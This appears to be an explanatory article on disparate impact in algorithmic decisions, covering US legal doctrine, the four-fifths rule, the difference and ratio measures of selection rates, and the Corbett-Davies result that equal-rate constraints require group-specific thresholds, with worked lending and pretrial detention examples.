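# Disparate impact as a fairness constraint on classifiers, and what it costs in utility

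## Classifiers, decision thresholds and the law of disparate impact

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually by a pattern learned from past cases. Banks use classifiers to choose which applicants get loans, and employers use them to choose which candidates get interviews. Judges across the United States consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Often the beneficial outcome (the loan, the interview, the release) goes to a smaller share of one group than of another. Computer scientists call this gap disparate impact, a term from US discrimination law. Some have proposed to remedy it by requiring the classifier to give the beneficial outcome to each group at the same rate.

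In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that the best decision rule under an equal-rates requirement generally applies different risk thresholds to different groups. They also used court data from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how much such a rule would reduce public safety.

### From attributes to a decision

A lender's classifier uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate an applicant's risk from visible attributes, such as income, debts and credit history. Risk is the probability that a stated event will happen, given all of a person's visible attributes. For the lender, the event is default. If Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the risk of a person with attributes x is Pr(Y = 1 | X = x).

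To turn an estimate of risk into a decision, a lender has to pick a threshold, the level of risk at which it starts refusing loans. The estimate and the threshold together make a decision rule, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues write as d(x), the probability that a person with attributes x receives a given action. Under a plain threshold rule, that probability is always 0 or 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender makes $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on a loan that ends in default. From an applicant with risk r it expects 1,000(1 − r) − 4,000r dollars, or 1,000 − 5,000r, which reaches zero at r = 0.2. So the lender should approve applicants below 20% and refuse the rest. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the general formula:

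t = (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

Here b₀₀ is the gain from approving someone who repays, and b₁₁ is the gain from refusing someone who would have defaulted. The losses are c₀₁, from approving someone who defaults, and c₁₀, from refusing someone who would have repaid. If a refusal neither earns nor costs the lender anything, b₁₁ and c₁₀ are zero and the formula gives 1,000/5,000, or 20% again. For a court deciding on detention, the formula reduces to the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the cost, the court should detain people whose risk is 50% or more.

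Now let 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans.

| Risk of default | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Lender's expected result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 200 | +$750 |
| 10% | 300 | 300 | +$500 |
| 30% | 200 | 200 | −$500 |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | −$1,500 |

With a threshold of 20% for everyone, the lender approves 700 applicants from A and 500 from B, so the selection rates are 70% and 50%. Two applicants with the same risk always get the same decision. The selection rates differ because more of B's members fall in the high-risk bands. If the lender approved everyone, it would expect 160 defaults in A and 250 in B. The groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group expected to default, are therefore 16% and 25%. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the base rates differ, and the cause might well be a past injustice.

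To bring B up to 70%, the lender can approve the 200 members of B whose risk is 30%. It should expect 140 of them to repay and 60 to default, which would reduce its expected profit of $750,000 by $100,000. Cutting A's approvals to 50% instead would cost the same amount, since the lender would give up 200 loans with an expected profit of $500 each. Either way, the lender no longer applies the same threshold to both groups. In the first case, it approves an applicant from B with a 30% risk but rejects an applicant from A with the same risk.

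The $100,000 is only the lender's loss. Another 140 people get loans and repay them. The other 60 default, and Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers bear some of the cost of a default through fees, penalties and damaged credit.

All this assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, but their errors can affect some groups more than others. One cause is label bias, where the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the real one. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained to predict arrests can overstate the risk of black defendants. The same score may also correspond to different risks in different groups. In the Broward County data, fewer than half of the women who scored seven out of ten on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. A court that applied a single cut-off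 to those scores would jail some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released.

### Two kinds of error, and two rival criteria

Even a perfectly estimated risk leads to wrong decisions about individuals, because a 10% risk still means that one person in ten defaults. A false positive is a case in which the classifier predicts the event and the event would not have happened; for the lender, this is a refused applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is the opposite mistake, an approved applicant who defaults. "Positive" refers here to the predicted event, so a positive is bad news for the applicant. (Papers about hiring often use the word the other way round, for the person who gets the job.)

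The single threshold of 20% produces these errors at different rates in the two groups. The lender refuses 190 of the 840 people in A who would repay, a false positive rate of 23%. In B it refuses 290 of 750, or 39%. The false negative rate is higher in A, where 31% of defaulters get a loan, compared with 16% in B.

Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call statistical parity or demographic parity, therefore compete with other definitions of fairness. Two of them matter most for what follows:

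- **False positive rate parity** requires that, among people for whom the event would not happen, the same share of every group receives the adverse decision.
- **Calibration** requires that, among people with the same risk score, the event happens equally often in every group.

The lender's scores are calibrated, because 30% of the people in the 30% band default in each group. Its decisions fail the other two criteria. Better modelling would not generally fix this. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), a survey of the competing definitions, describes a proof that a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for repayers and also for defaulters, unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

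Each criterion has known weaknesses. A lender could meet the equal-rates requirement by choosing carefully among A's applicants and picking B's at random, a loophole that Carey and Wu discuss as "laziness". Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against false positive rate parity on the grounds that a group's error rate depends on how its members' risks are distributed, and so can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. They also criticise calibration. A bank could score people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

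### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as an employer rejecting someone because of race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever its author intended. If the lender above chose its 20% threshold without considering race, a rejected applicant would have to rely on disparate impact.

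The Supreme Court first applied that theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, used high school diplomas and intelligence test scores to choose among workers, which disproportionately screened out black workers. The Court found that these criteria were not "significantly related to successful job performance". It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company's motive did not matter, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for doing the job well.

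Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now proceeds in three steps. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates them with the example of a rejected loan applicant.

1. **Disparity.** The applicant shows that approval rates differ between men and women. In employment cases, under the text in the U.S. Code, the plaintiff must also identify the particular practice that causes the gap. (Regulators often look for a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.)
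2. **Business necessity.** The lender may reply that the gap follows from a legitimate aim, for instance that its scoring model predicts default reasonably well. An employer has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by producing another model that serves the lender equally well and leaves a smaller gap.

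The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives a simpler case. An employer requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer argues that workers have to reach the shelves, and the applicants reply that it could buy step stools.

At the second step, the hypothetical lender could defend its 20% threshold as the point at which its loans start to lose money. At the third step, a rejected applicant from B could not just propose a higher threshold for B, because that costs the lender $100,000 and so does not serve it equally well. The applicant would need to propose a different model that sorts good borrowers from bad at least as accurately and approves more of B. The test does not require equal approval rates. Under a clause of Title VII, employers do not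 have to give a group preferential treatment merely because their workforce is out of balance with the population.

The doctrine reaches lending through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and housing through the Fair Housing Act, but a claim under the Constitution requires proof of intent. None of these statutes governs a judge's decision to jail a defendant before trial, so equal detention rates in the Broward County study are a proposed standard of fairness, not a legal requirement. The doctrine is unsettled even in employment. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the federal employment regulator's historic approach to disparate impact claims unconstitutional.

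### From a legal claim to a mathematical constraint

Computer scientists adopted the first of the three steps and dropped the other two. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) open *Certifying and removing disparate impact* with *Griggs*. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, and that an employer can excuse a disparity by showing business necessity, but they adopt a formula anyway. On their definition, a set of decisions has disparate impact if the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority group's is 0.8 or less. A programmer can compute this from each person's group and whether they were selected, without knowing what the job is. The lender above has disparate impact on this definition, since 50/70 is about 0.71.

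It is a short way from such a measure to a constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the strict version, in which the rates have to be equal:

E[d(X) | g(X)] = E[d(X)]

where g(X) is the person's group. In words, the average probability of receiving the action is the same in each group as in the whole population. A policymaker who accepts the constraint throws out every decision rule that breaks this equation and then picks the most useful of the rules that remain. Business necessity has no place in the procedure. A gap that a court would excuse counts exactly as much as one that a court would condemn.

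Lawyers and some computer scientists have objected to how machine learning uses these legal terms. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the metric named "disparate impact" captures only a fragment of that body of law. In court, they write, failing the 0.8 test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and the parties can argue at length over which population to compare against. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, find a similar problem with "disparate treatment". Machine learning papers often use the term for any rule that takes a protected attribute as an input, whereas a court asks whether someone meant to discriminate, and an algorithm has no intentions.

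These objections are valid, and they should worry anyone who sells software that promises legal compliance on the basis of one ratio, but they matter less for estimating how much utility the constraint sacrifices. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat equal rates as a standard that somebody might want to impose, not as a legal requirement, and calculate the resulting loss of utility. That loss is also close to what a defendant would have to argue about at the second step of a real claim, which concerns what the business would lose without the challenged practice. The third step concerns whether part of the gap could be removed without any such loss. Laufer and colleagues think that it often could, since developers can frequently build several models with the same accuracy that select quite different people.

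## How disparate impact is measured

The lender in the example approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Subtracting one selection rate from the other gives the first common measure of the gap:

difference = P(beneficial | A) − P(beneficial | B) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

Dividing one by the other gives the second:

ratio = P(beneficial | B) / P(beneficial | A) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71

If the rates are equal, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

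Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, trace the difference to Calders and Verwer (2010) and the ratio to Feldman and colleagues. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer altered a simple probabilistic classifier to make its decisions independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. They had in mind companies whose past decisions were biased, because a classifier trained on those records would learn the bias and the company could face heavy fines.

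Either measure becomes a constraint once somebody sets a tolerance:

|P(beneficial | A) − P(beneficial | B)| ≤ ε

P(beneficial | B) / P(beneficial | A) ≥ 0.8

The lender's cost depends heavily on the tolerance. Raising B's approval rate to 70% costs $100,000. If ε is 0.05, the rate only has to reach 65%, which takes 150 extra loans at 30% risk and costs $75,000. A ratio of 0.8 requires a rate of 56%, which takes 60 extra loans and costs $30,000.

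Which constraint is stricter also depends on the selection rates. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.5, which fails by a wide margin, but a difference of one percentage point, which would pass almost any ε. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 75% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though the difference is 15 points.

### Which decision counts as the benefit

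Suppose a lender approves 90% of one group and 80% of another. It must then deny 10% and 20%.

| Decision | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio of lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 |
| Denied | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0.50 |

Both rows describe the same decisions about the same people. The lender comfortably passes the 0.8 test on approvals, yet members of B are twice as likely to be denied. The difference is 10 points in both rows because (1 − p) − (1 − q) = q − p, so switching from approvals to denials changes only its sign. The ratio can change much more, because p/q does not determine (1 − p)/(1 − q). Watkins and colleagues likewise point out that swapping "yes" and "no" in Feldman's definition creates a different metric.

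Whether the ratio compares beneficial or adverse outcomes matters most when nearly everyone gets the beneficial one. A court that detained nobody from group A and 19% of group B would pass a 0.8 test on release rates, because it would release 100% of A and 81% of B. Requiring exactly equal rates removes this problem, since equal release rates imply equal detention rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied this constraint to Broward County.

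The ratio also depends on which group's rate is the denominator. Feldman and colleagues always divide the minority's rate by the majority's. If a lender approved 90% of the minority and 60% of the majority, the ratio would be 1.5, which would not count as disparate impact under their definition. Some classifiers in their experiments had ratios above 1, and they describe these as unfair to the majority. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing each group's rate by the highest rate of any group and reporting the lowest result. This also works for more than two groups. With selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the lowest ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

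### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice. The rule was still in the 2024 Code of Federal Regulations. The enforcement agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, if a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but generally not if it is above.

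The word "generally" matters because the same paragraph has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. Suppose an employer hires 50% of 50,000 male applicants and 45% of 50,000 female applicants. The ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce this gap, and the employer would have hired 2,500 more women at the men's rate.

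Conversely, the agencies may disregard a larger gap if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive produced an unusual pool of candidates. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6. Hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Drawing eight names at random from the twenty would give a split at least this uneven about 65% of the time. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at the procedure's results over a longer period or elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from a group's underrepresentation in the job.

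The Guidelines apply to employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, not to loans or bail, and they exclude age and disability claims. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, the EEOC discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

The four-fifths rule is not the legal test of disparate impact, even in employment cases. Watkins and colleagues point out that regulators with limited resources use it outside court, and that the significance tests judges prefer can give conflicting results. In *Stevenson v. City & County of San Francisco* (2016), one side's expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's exact test, while the other side's expert found one using a chi-squared test.

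They also trace how the regulation became the computer scientists' metric. A ratio that agencies would "generally" regard as evidence of disparate impact became its definition. The metric was extended from employment decisions to any yes-or-no decision, and the comparison group changed from the group with the highest rate to the majority group. The metric also left out the regulation's exceptions, though Feldman and colleagues did acknowledge in a footnote that their definition does not account for statistical significance. Developers then built the metric into fairness software, usually with the 0.8 threshold. One package, Aequitas, also applies a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates.

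The regulation's text supports Watkins and colleagues on this, but the confusion persists. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, still calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact.

### Small groups

The exception for small numbers has a statistical basis, and small numbers distort the ratio more than the difference. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) give a recent example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained a language model to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a court case, then trained a second version with a penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations and checked whether this reduced disparities.

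For gender, they compared 931 test documents that contained gendered words with 69 that contained none. These are the averages over seven articles and five training runs, with standard deviations for the ratio:

| Comparison | Measure | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (931 and 69 documents) | Ratio | 2.44 ± 0.35 | 3.56 ± 0.73 |
| Gender (931 and 69 documents) | Difference | 0.149 | 0.156 |
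| Ethnicity (136 and 864 documents) | Ratio | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 1.48 ± 0.08 |
| Ethnicity (136 and 864 documents) | Difference | 0.119 | 0.117 |

The penalty made the gender disparity look much worse when measured as a ratio, but hardly changed the difference. The ratio's denominator is the rate for the smaller group, which has only 69 documents, so each document changes that rate by 1.4 percentage points. If the model predicts a given article for two of those documents in one run and for only one in the next, the denominator halves and the ratio doubles, while the difference changes by 1.4 points. If it predicts the article for none of them, the ratio is undefined. El Kacemi and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the ratio.

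The difference is steadier but still imprecise. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, the gender gap in one run was 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.43. The list of gendered words also contained both "he" and "she", so the two sets of documents do not correspond to men and women. The figures illustrate how small groups affect the calculation, but they are not evidence of bias against either sex.

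### Predicting group membership

Both measures require a list of decisions. Feldman and colleagues wanted a test that works without access to the decision rule, which a company might want to keep secret. They imagine Alice, who runs a hiring algorithm, and Bob, who has to check it using only the data on the applicants. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups, no algorithm that uses the data can treat them very differently. So Bob tries to predict each applicant's group from the other attributes and measures how often he is wrong.

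The score is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on the two groups. Tossing a coin gives 50%, even if one group is much larger than the other.

To see the link with disparate impact, treat the lender's decisions as a prediction of group membership: guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused. This guess is wrong for the 30% of A that the lender refuses and the 50% of B that it approves, so the balanced error rate is 40%. Menon and Williamson prove that the relation is exact:

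difference = 1 − 2 × balanced error rate

For the lender, that is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Limiting the difference in selection rates is therefore the same as limiting how well the decisions reveal people's groups.

The ratio is harder to handle, because it also depends on how many people the rule selects. Write β for the minority's selection rate. If the ratio is 0.8 or less, the majority's rate is at least 1.25β, so the difference is at least 0.25β. Putting this into the formula above gives

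balanced error rate ≤ 1/2 − β/8

This is the threshold in Feldman's theorem. For the lender, β is 0.5, so the threshold is 43.75%. The error of 40% is below it, as expected for a ratio of 0.71.

In the certification test, Bob trains a classifier to predict group membership with the lowest balanced error he can get, and takes β from the data. If his error is above 1/2 − β/8, he certifies that no classifier using these data will have disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three data sets: 118 firefighters' promotion exams from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 census records. They also tried it on versions they had altered to make group membership harder to predict. The test wrongly certified only a few cases, all very close to the threshold.

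The weak point is β, which Bob measures from past decisions even though his certificate is supposed to cover any classifier, including one that selects far fewer people. Feldman and colleagues noticed that their bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero. They describe how a company might exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire, which lowers the share selected.

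Menon and Williamson prove that a high balanced error rate alone does not rule out a low ratio. For any ratio, they construct a classifier that has that ratio or worse and a balanced error rate of 50%. Their example is somewhat weak because the classifier selects nobody, which makes its ratio 0/0, but the problem also arises when people are selected. If a rule selects 2% of the majority and 1% of the minority, the ratio is 0.5 and the balanced error rate is 49.5%, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Reducing both selection rates proportionally brings the error arbitrarily close to 50% without changing the ratio. However, a balanced error rate of 40% or less does guarantee a ratio of 0.8 or less.

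They repair the test by weighting the two kinds of error differently. For a threshold of 0.8, the ratio passes exactly when

4/9 × (share of majority refused) + 5/9 × (share of minority selected) ≥ 4/9

The rule that selects 2% and 1% scores 0.441 and correctly fails, and the condition no longer contains β. When Menon and Williamson trained a range of models on the German credit data, this condition agreed with the ratio for every model.

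The corrected test is, however, a very demanding way to certify a whole data set. Selecting nobody scores exactly 4/9, so the data pass only if no rule scores lower. That requires every combination of attributes to be at most 1.25 times as common in the majority as in the minority. The lender's data fail because applicants with a 5% risk are twice as common in A as in B. Most data sets that contain useful information about people would probably fail too.

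### Comparing people who share a legitimate attribute

An overall gap can also appear when the lender treats the groups identically in every category of loan. Suppose it approves 80% of each group's applications for secured loans and 40% of each group's applications for unsecured loans. If three-quarters of A's applications are for secured loans, but only a quarter of B's are, the overall approval rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, the same gap as before.

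Conditional statistical parity is a version of the constraint that allows for this. It requires equal rates only among people who share certain attributes that the decision maker may legitimately consider. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write it as

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

where ℓ(X) stands for the legitimate attributes and g(X) for the group. In this example ℓ(X) is the type of loan, and the lender satisfies the condition. For a court it might be the number of prior convictions.

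*Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (2019) searches for discrimination patterns, which are combinations of sensitive attributes x and other attributes y whose degree of discrimination exceeds a chosen tolerance. The degree of discrimination is P(d | x, y) − P(d | y), the amount by which knowing x changes the chance of a favourable decision d for people who share y. If y is empty, keeping this difference within the tolerance is approximately statistical parity.

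The main difficulty is deciding which attributes are legitimate to condition on. With none, the condition is the same as statistical parity. If they include everything the lender knows except group membership, the condition is trivial, because any rule that ignores group membership satisfies it. In between, each added attribute allows more of the gap to count as justified. If neighbourhood counted as legitimate, a bank could turn away applicants from minority areas, just as it can under calibration. Loan type may be a fair explanation for the gap or a product of the same disadvantage (perhaps members of B have less property to offer as security). The formula doesn't determine which, so the choice needs a separate argument.

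Looking inside the categories can also reveal gaps that don't show in the total. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) reports an experiment with five standard classifiers on the census data. The classifiers' predictions had a slightly smaller overall gap than the original records, but a much larger gap in the worst subgroup. One classifier had an overall gap of zero because it gave everybody the same prediction.

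### Equal rates through careless selection

A rule can also have equal selection rates and still serve one group badly. This objection goes back to Dwork and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that equal rates don't limit which members of a group a decision maker picks. Carey and Wu call this loophole laziness. The lender's figures below show how much the choice can matter. Each row has a selection rate of 70%, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1 however the lender chooses from B.

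| 700 approvals from | Expected defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A, lowest risk first | 50 | $450,000 |
| B, lowest risk first | 100 | $200,000 |
| B, at random | 175 | −$175,000 |

If the lender chooses from B at random, it has 75 more defaults and turns away 75 more people who would have repaid. The decision maker may later use these poor results as a reason to select fewer people from that group, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their example, as Feldman and colleagues summarise it, is an employer that interviews both groups at equal rates but hires them at different rates, then cites its own hiring record as justification.

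Feldman and colleagues reply that this is a reason to measure hires instead of interviews. That works for the employer but not for the lender, whose approvals are already the final decision. The lender's careless choice shows up only later, in defaults, which neither the difference nor the ratio measures.

Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that similar individuals must receive similar outcomes. This standard would rule out the lottery in B, where two applicants with the same risk can get opposite decisions. But it requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the purpose of the decision, and Barach describes such measures as notoriously hard to obtain. Menon and Williamson see an infinite regress in trying to define "similar".

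The objection applies most strongly to a decision maker who only wants to pass the test. A lender that also wants to make money would approve B's safest applicants first, because choosing at random would lose it $375,000. It could still choose badly by accident if it has few records on B and its risk estimates for that group are little better than guesses.

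## The Corbett-Davies theorem: the best rule with and without equal rates

A lender that wants to make money meets an equal-rates requirement by approving the safest applicants in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a general version of this for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Under an equal-rates requirement, the best rule detains the riskiest people in each group, using a cut-off that depends on the group. Without the requirement, the best rule uses the same cut-off for everyone.

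In the Corbett-Davies model, d(x) is the probability that the court detains a person with attributes x, and Y is 1 if that person would commit a violent crime if released. Release is the beneficial outcome, so equal selection rates mean equal release rates and therefore equal detention rates.

### Immediate utility

Detention prevents some crimes, but it has social and economic costs. To put both on one scale, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a constant c between 0 and 1, which is the cost of one detention in units of crimes prevented. If c is 0.5, two detentions cost as much as one violent crime. The immediate utility of a rule is the expected number of crimes it prevents minus the cost of its detentions, per defendant:

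u(d, c) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)]

The court can't observe Y when it decides. It can only estimate the risk, p = Pr(Y = 1 | X). Take all the people with the same attributes x. The court detains a share d(x) of them, and a share p of those would have committed a crime, so the rule prevents p d(x) crimes per person at a cost of c d(x). Averaging over everyone gives

u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)]

Each detention therefore adds p − c to the total. With c at 0.5, detaining someone with a 70% risk adds 0.2, and detaining someone with a 40% risk subtracts 0.1. A rule that releases everybody has a utility of zero.

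The best unconstrained rule is to detain a person if p is above c and release them if p is below c. (At p = c it makes no difference.) The court can decide each case separately because one person's detention doesn't change the value of detaining anyone else. Group membership can matter only earlier, when the court estimates p, because p depends on every visible attribute, which may include race.

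Many machine learning papers measure accuracy, the share of decisions that match the outcome, instead of utility. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that accuracy is a special case. Correct decisions are detentions with Y = 1 and releases with Y = 0, and a little algebra gives

accuracy = 2u(d, 0.5) + 1 − E[Y]

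The rule doesn't affect the last two terms, so the most accurate rule also has the highest immediate utility at c = 0.5. The theorem therefore covers classifiers optimized only for accuracy.

### The best rule with equal detention rates

Suppose the court has to detain exactly 30% of each group. That fixes the number of detentions and their cost, so the court can do better only by choosing people whose detention prevents more crime. If a rule detains somebody with a 30% risk and releases somebody from the same group with a 60% risk, the court can swap them. The group's detention rate stays at 30%, and the expected number of crimes falls by 0.3. The court can keep swapping until everyone it detains from a group is at least as risky as everyone it releases from that group, which amounts to a risk threshold for each group.

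The constraint lowers utility because it rules out swaps between groups, which would often prevent even more crime but would change the detention rates.

The same argument shows that, for any common rate α, the best way to detain a share α of each group is to detain the riskiest α of each. Feldman and colleagues had already proposed a very similar method, which converts each person's score into a percentile within their own group and then applies one cut-off to the percentiles. A black defendant riskier than 90% of black defendants gets the same converted score as a white defendant riskier than 90% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this method is optimal only if the court converts the risk estimates, not the separate attributes that go into them.

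It remains to choose α. Let w_g be group g's share of all defendants, and let t_g(α) be the threshold at which the court detains a share α of that group. If the court raises α slightly, it adds the people who sit right at the threshold in each group. A share w_g of these come from group g, and their risk is t_g(α). Utility therefore changes at the rate

Σ w_g t_g(α) − c

As α rises, the court must also detain less risky people, so every threshold falls, and so does the rate at which utility changes with α. Utility is therefore a strictly concave function of α, so it can have only one peak. This means only one common rate is best, and the optimal rule is unique except for changes that affect a zero share of the population.

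At the peak the rate of change is zero, so

Σ w_g t_g = c

The thresholds, weighted by group size, average to c. Corbett-Davies and colleagues express this by saying that the marginal person detained has probability c of reoffending. Under equal rates, this probability is an average over groups, and the marginal detainee is riskier than c in one group and less risky in another.

The paper does not give the thresholds explicitly, but Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, do. For two groups their formula is

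t₁ = c + s / w₁ and t₂ = c − s / w₂

where s is just large enough to bring the rates together. Multiplying each threshold by its group's share and adding them gives c again. The formula also shows that the smaller group's threshold moves further. If group 1 makes up 10% of defendants and c is 0.5, the thresholds might be 0.68 for group 1 and 0.48 for everyone else. Changing the detention rate of a small group by one percentage point involves fewer people, so it's cheaper to make most of the adjustment there.

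Under conditional statistical parity, the court solves the problem separately for each value of the legitimate attribute. If that attribute is the number of prior convictions, the court solves it once for defendants with no convictions, again for those with one, and so on. Each threshold then depends on both group and convictions. An earlier method by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders equalised the groups' detention rates within each category while keeping the category's overall rate unchanged. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this can produce suboptimal group thresholds, since the constraint may change the best overall rate.

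### An example with two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 800 defendants. Risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 in group A and between 0.2 and 1 in group B, so each group has 100 people in every band of width 0.1 in its range. Let c be 0.5.

With a single threshold of 0.5, the court detains 300 people from A and 500 from B. To equalise the rates, it must set B's threshold 0.2 above A's, because B's distribution is A's moved up by 0.2. The groups are the same size, so the two thresholds also have to average 0.5, which makes them 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

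| | Single threshold | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Threshold for B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Detained from A | 300 (37.5%) | 400 (50%) |
| Detained from B | 500 (62.5%) | 400 (50%) |
| Crimes prevented | 570 | 560 |
| Crimes by people released | 230 | 240 |
| Utility per defendant | 0.10625 | 0.100 |

The court detains 800 people either way. Under equal rates, it detains 100 members of A whose risks are between 40% and 50% (45% on average) and releases 100 members of B whose risks are between 50% and 60% (55% on average). This exchange leads to ten more crimes, and the court detains ten more people who would not have committed one.

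How large these ten crimes look depends on what they are divided by. The same change in the rule lowers utility by 5.9%, raises crime by released defendants by 4.3%, and reduces accuracy from 71.25% to 70%.

The court could also equalise the rates by moving only one threshold. It could keep A's at 0.5 and raise B's to 0.7, releasing 200 people from B with an average risk of 60%. Each release loses 0.1 of utility (a crime risk of 0.6 minus the 0.5 saved by not detaining the person), so the total loss is equivalent to 20 crimes. Lowering A's threshold to 0.3 and leaving B's unchanged would also lose the equivalent of 20 crimes, twice the loss from splitting the adjustment between the groups.

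The groups in this example have different base rates, 40% and 60%, but the conflict doesn't depend on that. Suppose one group's risks are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and another's from 0 to 1. Both have a base rate of 50%, yet a single threshold of 0.6 would detain 33% of the first group and 40% of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have equal average risk, but one has more people at the high-risk end. A single threshold satisfies statistical parity only if the same share of each group is above c, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

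### Closing half the gap costs a quarter as much

Suppose the court moves each threshold by an amount s, to 0.5 − s for A and 0.5 + s for B. It then detains 1,000 × s more people from A and releases 1,000 × s more from B. The average risk of the people released is higher by s than that of the people newly detained, so there are 1,000 × s² extra crimes. The gap in detention rates starts at 25 percentage points and falls by an amount proportional to s.

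| Gap in detention rates | Thresholds for A and B | Extra crimes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0 |
| 18.75 points | 0.475 and 0.525 | 0.6 |
| 12.5 points | 0.450 and 0.550 | 2.5 |
| 6.25 points | 0.425 and 0.575 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0.400 and 0.600 | 10 |

Halving the gap loses a quarter as much utility as closing it completely, and closing the last quarter of the gap loses seven times as much as closing the first. The loss grows faster because the court starts by swapping detained and released people whose risks are very close to 50%, for whom detention and release are almost equally good. Later it has to swap people with clearly different risks.

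The loss in utility also depends on how many people have risks close to c. If twice as many members of each group were near the threshold, the court could exchange the same number of people by shifting the thresholds half as far, and the loss would be half as large. If hardly anyone were near it, the court would soon have to detain people it considers fairly safe.

The exact square comes from the even spread of risks, but a weaker result holds much more generally. Zeng and colleagues prove that the loss of utility is a convex function of the permitted difference in rates, so removing each further point of the gap loses at least as much utility as removing the one before. Menon and Williamson had proved this earlier, and they caution that their proof does not extend to the ratio of rates.

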